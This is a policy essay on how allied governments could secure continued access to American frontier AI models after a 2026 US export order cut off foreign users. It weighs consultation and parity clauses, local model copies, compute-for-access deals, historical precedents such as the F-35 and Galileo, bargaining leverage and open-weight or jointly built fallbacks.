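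American regulators often put rules into effect before hearing public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chip exports issued in November, took effect on the day it was published, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

A consultation clause needs to name the office that must consult. The State Department did not have to be involved in the June decision, so a promise of talks "between the two governments" might have produced a meeting with diplomats who did not know about the letter. A clause binding the Commerce Department would probably not have stopped the order. But an allied official could have asked how Anthropic was supposed to tell Canadian users from American ones, and the answer might have led Lutnick to write a narrower order.

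### Parity and exemptions

Under a parity clause, the partner's users get the same models at the same time as users in the host state. The clause would have made no difference with Fable 5, because Americans and foreigners lost access on the same evening and regained it on the same day. It would have helped with Mythos 5 from 26 June, when Lutnick let listed American organisations use the model again, and helped more in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

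A parity clause that promises a partner the same model should also reserve a stated amount of computing capacity for that partner. A developer short of computing power may prefer to serve customers at home, and the partner cannot stockpile a model's answers as it could stockpile oil. *Import Imperatives*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, distinguishes the risk of a complete cut-off from two milder ones, rising prices and a supplier slowing the service. Leicht would limit price rises by making it easy to change suppliers, and reduce the danger of a slowdown by buying from data centres in several countries.

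Exemptions would keep essential users connected when others lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to create them for allied cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident response teams. Lutnick exempted American infrastructure in his second letter, so the Commerce Department can administer an exemption list. But it took him two weeks, and he left out allied organisations.

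A clause exempting listed accounts would probably have helped most in June among the clauses that left Washington free to restrict the models, provided the parties had drawn up the list in advance. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, but it could have recognised accounts it had already verified. A French hospital and the EU's cybersecurity agency could have stayed connected while everyone else was cut off. Each exemption would also have given attackers another account to steal, so the host state would want strict checks on who used the exempt accounts.

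### A copy in the partner's territory

A copy of Fable 5 run by a partner's staff on the partner's machines would have kept working on the night of 12 June. Nobody in Washington could have switched it off remotely unless the developer had built in a licence check.

The law would have been less clear. Woodward and Rogoyski say the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The partner might have needed a licence to pass its copy from one ministry to another, and Anthropic would have needed one to send the new filter. The partner could have ended up with a working model that nobody was allowed to protect against the jailbreak. An agreement to provide a local copy therefore needs a second clause permitting security updates for as long as the partner keeps the model.

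The partner also has to run the copy itself. If an American cloud company runs it, that company must obey an American order even when the data centre is in Singapore. The November rule makes this harder for some countries. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American operator can therefore get chips for a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean operator. This helps the Commerce Department keep chips away from Chinese users, but also leaves more of the region's computing power with companies that must obey American orders.

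### Remedies

Compensation would not have restored access to Fable 5 any sooner, and it might not have covered the customer's losses. A refund for eighteen days returns only 60 per cent of a month's fee, however much the customer lost. A clause requiring the developer to pay for all the damage would be worth more, but few developers would accept liability for damage caused by an order they cannot refuse.

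The host state could agree to pay for the effects of its own orders, and an arbitrator could set the sum. Washington would probably resist, since a large bill might discourage it from stopping a dangerous model. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest enforceable guarantees of continuity and "fallback purchase rights". These rights might let a partner that lost access to a model buy chips or another developer's model without a new American licence.

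The most dependable remedies are those a partner can apply without a court, such as cutting off supplies the developer needs.

### Computing power in return for access

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his version of this exchange "compute-for-access". Developers need enormous computing capacity to run trained models in response to users' requests, a process called inference. A partner offers a site, electricity and quick permits for a large data centre, and American companies pay for the building and chips. In return, the developer promises in writing to offer its frontier models in the partner's market on the same terms as in the American commercial market.

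The bargain depends on a shortage of computing capacity. Each extra user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else, so a large population of eager customers gives a country less bargaining power than it did with ordinary software. Leicht notes in *Cut Off*, an essay that predates the June order, that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had turned to a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. How quickly a country can supply capacity also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht says 18 to 24 months is a realistic time to build a big data centre, and he thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal.

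Leicht prefers deals with developers to deals with Washington, which can use a technology agreement to press unrelated demands. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and that December the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks. But a developer, OpenAI, also disappointed Britain when it drew back from its planned data centre project there, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

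The company then becomes the partner's ally in Washington. If the US government considered a restriction, the developer, the cloud company and perhaps Nvidia would lobby to exempt the countries where they had built, because they would have contracts and billions of dollars at stake there.

Companies have changed American export policy before. In April 2025 the government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restriction, and in July the administration said it would grant licences. But in June 2026 Anthropic could not prevent the order, even though its whole foreign business was at stake. A company with a foreign data centre also will not always take the partner's side. The report that led to the cut-off came from Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centres abroad.

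### An export order overrides the contract

The main objection, which Tom Reed put to Leicht in an 80,000 Hours interview on 19 June, is that developers would be powerless if the government ordered them to withdraw access in the crises where a partner most needs it. Reed cited a report in *Wired* that the Fable cut-off order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration said had ties to China.

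Leicht called the Fable case a red herring. Nobody had access to the model at the time, so Britain was no worse off than the United States, and Anthropic would have kept a promise of equal access. He wants to insure partners against an economic gap, in which American firms can use a model and foreign firms cannot. He thinks security concerns would rarely be strong then, because a government that feared a model would be unlikely to let the entire American market use it.

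The text of the order weakens this reply. The order covered only foreigners, so the parity Leicht noticed was an accident. The Commerce Department had treated a model as safe enough for the American public but too dangerous for foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality, the next order could, on security grounds, create the gap he wants to prevent. The partial return of Mythos 5, a week after the interview, created such a gap.

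Leicht's argument is stronger when a restriction has an economic motive or when an official has forgotten about allies. In those cases, it may be enough that someone involved in the decision has a reason to ask for an exemption. Leicht accepts that data centres would matter less for models as restricted as Mythos. For access to those models, the partner's organisations would have to meet security standards, probably American ones, and show that they had no worrying links to China.

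### What the American programmes promise

The Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program to applications in April 2026. Companies form a group that can supply a complete system, including chips, data services, models, security and finished applications, and American officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. Companies in approved groups may receive diplomatic support, quicker review of export licences and referrals for government finance, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

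All these benefits go to the sellers. The notice contains no commitment on how long buyers may use what they buy, and it states that approval does not guarantee an export licence. A government could choose a package that American diplomats had recommended and still be refused the chips or, later, the model.

One provision could help buyers indirectly. In exceptional cases, the department may let a foreign company supply the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its home country. A French buyer could in principle combine American chips with a model from the French developer Mistral. An American order to a model developer would not apply to Mistral. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* also argues for combining American and allied technology, because allies fear that a wholly American system might contain a "kill switch".

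Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

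In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published the day before the June order, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A promise of continued access would answer their criticism, because companies cannot make one on their own.

Pax Silica, the American-led group on the AI supply chain, gives its members no such promise either. Its declaration sets out shared aims and is not a supply contract. Britain, Japan and South Korea had belonged for six months when their users lost Fable 5. The European Union joined in late June, while it was still waiting for Mythos 5. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The programme may help allies build data centres,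 but it does not ensure that they can keep running a model in them.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious arrangement with the United States. The two governments announced in May 2025 that American companies would run the data centres in Abu Dhabi and that the Emirates would finance data centres at least as large in the United States. The announced terms covered chips, investment and security, but did not guarantee continued access to any model or prompt delivery of chips. The United States granted the first export licences for Nvidia's chips about five months after the announcement.

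Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, considers the Emirati deal a success for a country that negotiated from strength and became a valued partner. But Leicht says the Emirates struggled even to get permission for the chips and could not have asked for much more. Both may be right, since a country can do well out of a deal that does not protect it against a later order. Chatham House itself advises countries that commit to one superpower to seek a bilateral agreement that sets out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them.

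More recent deals follow the same pattern. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" worth of advanced chips. Permission to buy chips is valuable, and the United States cannot easily take back chips already in Qatar. But the chips cannot run a closed American model unless its developer supplies the weights or operates the site.

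Leicht says the Stargate Norway project began to move towards trading computing power for access. But the talks came before countries felt an urgent need for guarantees, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of the project, which is now largely Microsoft's.

Project Glasswing provides a frontier model to organisations abroad, and Axios reported that Anthropic and the administration continued to expand the programme after the June controls ended. But the programme admits individual organisations and gives their governments no right to a place. A place also doesn't entitle an organisation to the next model. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only as American organisations were moving to Mythos 5.1.

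### Britain's demand over the F-35

Britain was the only country to join the American F-35 fighter programme at the highest level of partnership, and it promised $2 billion towards the aircraft's development. By 2006 British ministers feared that Britain would own aircraft it could not repair or modify without American permission. Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that March that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate it independently.

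In May, George W. Bush and Tony Blair declared that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Drayson signed the production agreement in December, saying he had the assurances he needed.

The assurances were narrower than that phrase suggests. In 2009 an American official on the programme said that no partner would receive the F-35's source code. Britain prepares its mission data, which the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars and other threats, at a laboratory it shares with Australia and Canada on an American air base in Florida. Spare parts come from an international pool that the American-led programme manages. Britain can decide whether to send its F-35s on a mission. If the United States withdrew its support, the aircraft would still fly at first but become less useful as parts ran out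 and the data aged.

Even so, Britain is better protected than a government that uses an AI model over the internet, because the aircraft are in British hangars. A partner with a local copy of a model would be in roughly Britain's position.

The timing of Drayson's demand also helped him. Britain had spent money on development but had not yet committed to production, and members of Parliament were pressing ministers to prepare a "plan B". Washington could therefore believe that Britain might buy a different aircraft.

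### Europe's decision to build Galileo

The United States runs GPS and for years deliberately limited the accuracy of its civilian signal, typically to about 100 metres. In 1996 President Clinton promised to provide the signal free worldwide and to stop degrading it within ten years. He ended the degradation in May 2000. The American armed forces could still deny the signal to users in a particular region.

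European transport ministers approved the development of Galileo, a separate system under civilian control, in March 2002. The American government had argued that Galileo was unnecessary and might interfere with military GPS signals. The two sides settled the dispute over frequencies in a 2004 agreement and made their civilian signals compatible. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, years late and at several times its original budget.

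Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friends of the United States duplicated GPS because they could lose access to it and "assurances are never fully credible". They expect the problem to be worse with AI, since private developers also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

Besides distrusting Washington, European governments wanted contracts for their space industries and a share of the market for navigation equipment, so some might have built Galileo even if they had trusted Washington completely. Still, Europe went ahead even though Clinton had kept his promise early, which shows that a good record was not enough.

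In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. A later president could have reversed a promise not to degrade the signal, but could not easily add the missing equipment to satellites already in orbit. A partner negotiating access to an AI system might ask for a similar technical safeguard, such as a local copy of the model that runs without a remote licence check.

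Building a substitute is much harder for AI than for satellite navigation. Navigation satellites provide much the same service for a decade or more, so Galileo was still useful despite arriving late. An AI system that took fourteen years from approval to first use would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Leicht estimates that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model.

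### Promises weaken once the partner has paid

A partner's sunk costs, the money it cannot recover, change its bargaining position. Suppose, using invented figures, that a partner spends 100 on power lines, a site and new software for its ministries, and that access to the foreign system will be worth 130 to it. If it leaves the arrangement, it can recover 30 by putting the site to another use.

Before the partner builds, it can refuse any condition that costs it more than 30, because the deal would then lose money. After it has built, leaving is worth 30 and staying is worth 130, so it will accept new conditions that cost it up to 100. At that limit, it ends up 70 worse off than if it had never signed. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It can happen even if the host state didn't plan it, because a new government can notice that its partner can no longer afford to leave.

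The November chip rule shows how terms can change after companies have invested. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its licence requirement to stop Chinese companies from using American chips abroad, which is a serious concern, but Malaysia and Singapore already had large data centre industries by then. A Malaysian company with an unfinished data centre cannot recover what it spent on the building, and it must now get a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia may be able to import without one.

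This can also happen between European allies, as Britain found with Galileo. By 2018 it had contributed about £1.2 billion to the system. The European Commission then told it that leaving the EU would end its access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments, and Britain did not get its money back. EU rules, which Britain had helped to write, kept the most sensitive work for member states.

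The most direct protection is a payment from the host state on exit. In the numerical example, a payment of 70 would make leaving worth 100, so the partner would again refuse any new condition costing it more than 30. The agreement would have to treat new conditions as a withdrawal of service. Otherwise the host state could keep the service running, keep adding conditions, and never owe the payment.

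A partner can also avoid paying everything at the start. It could build a data centre in four stages and begin each new stage only after receiving the models promised for the previous one. It could offer cheap electricity month by month, which it can stop, rather than a grant. Leicht also advises against data centres that tie a country to one developer's models. A site that can run other models loses less of its value if the first supplier leaves.

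Leicht's exchange of computing power for access is meant to shift the sunk costs from the partner to American companies, which pay for the data centre. If they break their promise, the partner cuts off the electricity and leaves them with an expensive building they cannot use. This should make a developer careful about withdrawing a model for commercial reasons.

The threat to cut off power is much less useful against an export order, because the company has not chosen to break its promise. Carrying it out would punish the company, which is the partner's best advocate in Washington, and shut down machines the partner might need. The agreement could instead let the partner take over the site after, say, 30 days without service, paying a fair rent for the chips and running whatever models it could lawfully get. The company would still earn income, and the partner would have computers for its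 hospitals, though not the model it had been promised.

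## Why a host state would agree: leverage, fallbacks and self-restraint

Most protections a partner might want require the host state's agreement, and the host will agree only if a deal leaves it better off than refusing. Each side compares the terms on offer with its outside option, what it can fall back on if the talks fail. A partner gains bargaining power when its own outside option improves or the host's gets worse.

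A simple model, based on work the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, illustrates this. Suppose a deal on a frontier system is worth 200 (an invented figure) to the two sides together. Each side first gets what it would have had without a deal, and they split the rest equally.

| Situation | Partner without a deal | Host without a deal | Partner's share of the 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner has little to fall back on | 20 | 100 | 60 |
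| Partner has a good fallback | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Partner can withhold supplies at a small cost to itself | 10 | 60 | 75 |
| Withholding supplies costs both sides the same | −20 | 60 | 60 |

The good fallback raises the partner's share by 20 even if the partner never uses it. Withholding supplies works almost as well if the partner loses only 10 and the host loses 40, but the partner gains nothing if both lose 40. The host must also believe the partner would carry out its threat to withhold supplies.

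### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could leave.

But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could count on public money to replace the lost revenue. A host state could similarly lose the partners that care most about their autonomy and be left with those least able to object.

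A state that leaves a joint arrangement can lose its power to block the other members' plans, as France did when it left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. For years, France had blocked NATO's adoption of "flexible response", a strategy that relied less on early nuclear retaliation. The other allies adopted it the year after France left.

Woodward and Rogoyski say the theory of weaponised interdependence would predict the search for other suppliers after June 2026: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Some of this exit had little to do with Anthropic's models. According to the German Marshall Fund, France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace data software from the American company Palantir with software from a French firm, ChapsVision. The change makes the agency less dependent on Palantir, but once it has switched, it can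 no longer threaten to leave.

Hirschman thought a boycott combined exit and voice, because customers leave but promise to return if the organisation improves. A partner could likewise move some of its ministries' work to another model and publish its terms for bringing the work back.

### What partners can withhold

Hirschman studied trade as a source of power in an earlier book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so only Germany could threaten to stop the trade. Whatever the trade is worth, the side that would find it harder to replace its partner is weaker.

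Some American allies are very hard to replace in chip-making. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2024 it sold 44 of them for about €8.3 billion. By most estimates, Japanese companies supply about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which these machines print. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's leading processors. In 2025, SK Hynix in South Korea sold more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

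An embargo would work slowly, however, and it would hurt other allies first. EUV machines last for many years, so stopping new sales would limit the growth of chip production without cutting current output. ASML could do damage sooner by withholding spare parts and engineers. But most of the machines that produce American AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands could hardly hurt the United States without hurting those two allies as well. Customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States provided about half of ASML's revenue in 2024. The United States could also retaliate by stopping ASML's production, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light sources.

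A state that restricts exports can damage its own companies, as Japan did in 2019. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. The factories kept running and found other sources. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, fell by more than 80 per cent between 2018 and 2020.

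China had more success against the United States in 2025. That April it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, and American carmakers soon ran short of magnets. Washington eased several restrictions on technology exports in the truces that followed. But unlike the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, China doesn't depend on American forces for its defence.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, proposes a more limited use of these supplies, as a "coercion shield" for an allied project to build a frontier model. If Washington blocked the sale of American chips to the project, its members would restrict lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. They would ask only that the chip sales continue. Nvidia depends on the same supplies, so it would have a strong reason to support the members in Washington. Leicht still considers this a highly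 risky bet, because the allies would be using their best leverage to protect one project instead of to bargain for access.

Partners can also withhold cooperation on export controls. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control regime for frontier AI will be credible unless the countries in the chip supply chain actively participate. Withholding cooperation may even earn a partner money. Chinese customers accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024, when Dutch rules already barred it from selling them EUV machines, and looser rules would let it sell more. But selling more would harm the partners' security, since better chips would help China, which most of these governments consider a threat.

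Sites for data centres give a partner leverage mainly before anyone builds on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data-centre economics and found that the time needed to get power matters most, ahead of electricity prices and tax incentives. It estimates that a year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A partner that can connect a site a year earlier than its rivals therefore has something valuable to offer in exchange for access. If it withholds the site, it loses the investment, and the developer may build elsewhere.

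Markets are a weaker lever while developers are short of computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects adoption to help a partner, since a developer would lose more revenue by cutting off a country that used its models heavily. The country would also lose more, so in the model above, the partner gains only if adoption worsens the developer's outside option more than its own. A government can improve its chances by writing software that can switch between models.

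### A model to fall back on

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site that compares models, while costing 40 per cent less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. With the weights, partners could apparently have a model close to the frontier that nobody could switch off.

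A week after the release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published a less encouraging result for cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work in June. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On average, they were able to run any code they liked on the target, the most serious result, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

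The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

An ordinary customer would get less help from the American models than these scores suggest, because the testers switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The network had no active defenders, and the testers ran only a small selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3. They updated the assessment on 12 August, but it still describes that summer's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

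Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its index of overall capability since January 2026. Britain's AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from as much as ten through most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that American evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, to be about eight months behind across five fields.

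*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the tests. A government choosing a fallback would do better to test candidates on its own unpublished tasks than to rely on a ranking.

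Running Kimi K3 domestically takes far less equipment than building such a model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It uses only 104 billion of them to produce each piece of text, which saves computation, but the machine must keep all of them in memory. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. AMD, an American chip company, describes running the model on one machine with eight of its MI355X processors, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory.

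A machine that can load the model may still be too small to serve a country. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more processors for production use and has published no official minimum, according to Northflank, which sells hosting for such models. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, 64 processors would cost about $2.6 million, before electricity, networking and staff. A health service or a tax office might need many such groups. The chips would probably be American too, so the partner should buy them before any dispute with Washington.

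AISI points out that an organisation can host an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. Being a few months behind the frontier may hardly matter for summarising patient records or drafting letters. Given the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 is a much better fallback for office work than for cyber defence, the use allied governments worried about most in June.

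The fallback also depends on decisions in Beijing and perhaps in Washington. China could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. The Decoder reports that an American official claims Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by distillation, which means training on the answers of another model, in this case an American one. If the claim is right, tighter American access rules would hold back the fallback as well as the service it was meant to replace. Leicht similarly argues that no developer following close behind the leaders can copy a frontier model it isn't allowed to access.

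### A joint project without the United States

Partners could avoid both dependencies by building a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford University institute, argues that this is feasible for "bridge powers". These countries have good researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to compete alone.

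The blueprint projects that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion. The European Union has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Members would pool these resources and look for methods that do not require matching American spending.

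Leicht's estimate is about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures may be well off and gives them mainly to show the order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to citizens and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up at American companies | 65 |
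| Rented computers and existing supercomputers for the first months | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The two estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The blueprint gives the cost of one training run and one cluster, and notes that these are not annual budgets. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole company over four years, including the experiments and failed attempts that precede a good model. His computing budget alone would pay for thirteen or fourteen of the clusters that the blueprint projects for 2028. He assumes 3 million advanced chips, while the five gigafactories would have about half a million.

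The aims differ too. Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because its members would still gain researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that stays a few months behind fails at its main purpose. If the United States restricts only the best models, a second-best one does not replace them, and if it does not restrict them, importing them is cheaper than building one. Abecassis and colleagues hope that new methods will reduce the need for chips. Leicht thinks this is unlikely, since American developers have more computing power to find the same methods.

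Leicht's figure is the better guide to the cost of matching the leaders. Even the $125 billion a year it implies is less than a fifth of the $700 billion that five American companies plan to invest in 2026. Brookings cites the $700 billion in arguing that no coalition of middle powers can match those companies dollar for dollar. It would focus a joint effort on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than price. For a partner that mainly wants a better fallback, the blueprint's cheaper partnership may be enough. In *The Future’s Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises Leicht's essay but objects that his cost estimate could become an argument for doing nothing.

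Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that newer techniques make it easier for data centres in different countries to work on a single training run. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity. But developers have not yet shown that the most attractive of these techniques work at the scale of the largest models, and pooling data centres does not create more chips. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States and will probably remain far behind until at least 2030.

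The United States could make the project much harder. It could refuse to sell chips, and American developers could refuse to supply the coding agents that now do much of the work in their own laboratories. Leicht told Reed that he also expected retaliation in unrelated areas, such as tariffs and intelligence sharing, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. He expects a first model within months of the first data centres opening and perhaps a frontier model after two years. Members would need to stay committed throughout.

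Washington would have a strong incentive to offer one of the project's members a separate deal. Leicht imagines it tempting Britain with data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. The project would have served that country very well as a bargaining chip, but the others would be left with a more expensive project and one fewer member. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money and staff irrevocably at the start.

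### A credible turn to China

Davidson thinks building a joint frontier model would be too hard for these countries. He recommends instead that they help the United States compete with China and demand continued access to frontier AI in return. He thinks the demand needs a threat behind it, and China is the only other source. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, he argues, partners should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of to the United States.

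Davidson's argument depends on the race being close. If either country could win, chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands might decide the result, and the United States would concede a lot to keep them coming. He expects the allies' leverage to weaken over time, because once the United States had built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, it might no longer need their chips. He therefore suggests that allies eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so they could destroy the hardware if Washington broke its promise. He accepts that governments would not now consider selling to China, but expects them to change their minds as AI becomes more powerful.

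The first difficulty is that the partners with the most leverage also have the most to fear from China. Taiwan could hardly threaten to arm the country that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection, so Washington could respond to a threat over chips by threatening to withdraw troops. The plan also requires several suppliers to act together, so the United States could defeat it by winning over only one or two of them.

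A partner that turned to China would also still depend on a foreign government. Beijing could withdraw a service as quickly as Washington did, and the partner would have helped China build better systems. Even preparing to switch might harm the partner. American officials justified the June controls partly by the risk that China would get hold of the models, so a partner visibly building ties with Beijing would give them a reason to restrict its access first.

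President Trump's response to Canada in January 2026 shows the likely reaction. After Canada agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, a much smaller concession than supplying lithography machines, he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China.

Using Chinese open-weight models is a milder and more believable step. It costs little, a government can reverse it, and it does not require anyone to supply the Chinese army with chips. But it gives a partner less leverage than Davidson wants, because the United States loses only a customer.

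### The host's case for keeping the decision

None of this leverage matters if the host believes that sharing the decision would put its own people in danger. The strongest version of its argument runs as follows:

1. A frontier system could do great harm in an enemy's hands, and every government with a share in controlling it adds people who might leak its secrets.
2. A crisis may leave only hours to act, and governments rarely agree that fast.
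3. American voters can remove their own government but not a foreign one, so a foreign vote would give power over Americans to people who do not answer to them.
4. American companies and taxpayers bear most of the cost of development. Partners with a vote could enjoy the benefits, or insist on costly caution, without paying their share.
5. The host should therefore keep the final decision for itself.

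The first premise is a good reason to limit who holds the weights or works on the model, but a weaker reason to deny partners a vote, because they can judge most releases from test results. The premise also had little to do with allied users in June, who never held the weights.

The need for speed justifies letting the host state act before consulting allies, but the June controls lasted eighteen days. Urgency on the Friday evening does not explain why allied hospitals and cyber agencies still had no hearing the following week.

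The premise about voters is harder to rebut where American lives are at stake, as in the military use of a model. But when the United States cuts off a foreign health service, most of the people affected are foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections or otherwise hold the officials to account. The principle that officials should answer to the people their decisions affect supports giving partners a say in decisions that fall mainly on them.

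A host can fairly accuse a partner that wants to veto training runs of free-riding, because American developers would lose revenue while everyone benefited from the added safety. That complaint is weaker against a partner that pays for its access, and the host can ask for more money or chips in return for a vote. The host could also cite a warning from Davidson, who wants stronger partners, that if more countries have powerful AI, they may race each other, and it becomes harder to keep everyone from building biological weapons.

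Together, the premises make a good case for the host to guard the weights and act first in an emergency, but not for it to decide alone whether civilian users stay cut off.

American officials have given narrower reasons in public. The administration defended the June order by citing the model's hacking ability and the risk of its spread, and in September an official said Washington wanted to protect American systems first. Officials have also opposed shared control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Yet the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called failing to meet foreign demand for American AI "an unforced error", because customers would turn to rivals. Officials therefore recognise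 that partners have other options, but they treat this as a reason to sell them AI rather than to give them a say.

### Why a leading state might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that a leading state can gain by limiting its own power. He studied the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victor can force weaker states to obey, but doing so drains its resources, and they will resist when they can. If it accepts rules and institutions that restrain it, weaker states have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and they accept its leadership in return. The arrangement may then survive after the victor's lead has shrunk. Ikenberry thought democracies could make this bargain more easily, since allies can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

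The United States after 1945 is his main example. It tied itself to Europe through NATO and to its trading partners through shared economic institutions, and most of these allies stayed with it for decades. Intelsat fits the theory on a smaller scale, because the United States gave up its voting majority while it still led in satellites.

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 2001 that postwar institutions did little to restrain the United States when it had strong reasons to act. Its allies may have stayed with it because they feared the Soviet Union. The history of atomic cooperation supports him, since Congress ended cooperation with Britain in 1946, when the American lead was greatest.

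Ikenberry's bargain may also appeal less to a state that expects AI to widen its lead. A leading state has a reason to fix favourable rules while it can if it foresees its own decline, but it may prefer to wait if it expects to grow stronger. American officials can't be sure whether their country's lead will grow or shrink. A Chinese developer could catch up, or a new method could make America's expensive data centres less important. The United States would then want partners that had not spent the previous years building ways to do without it.

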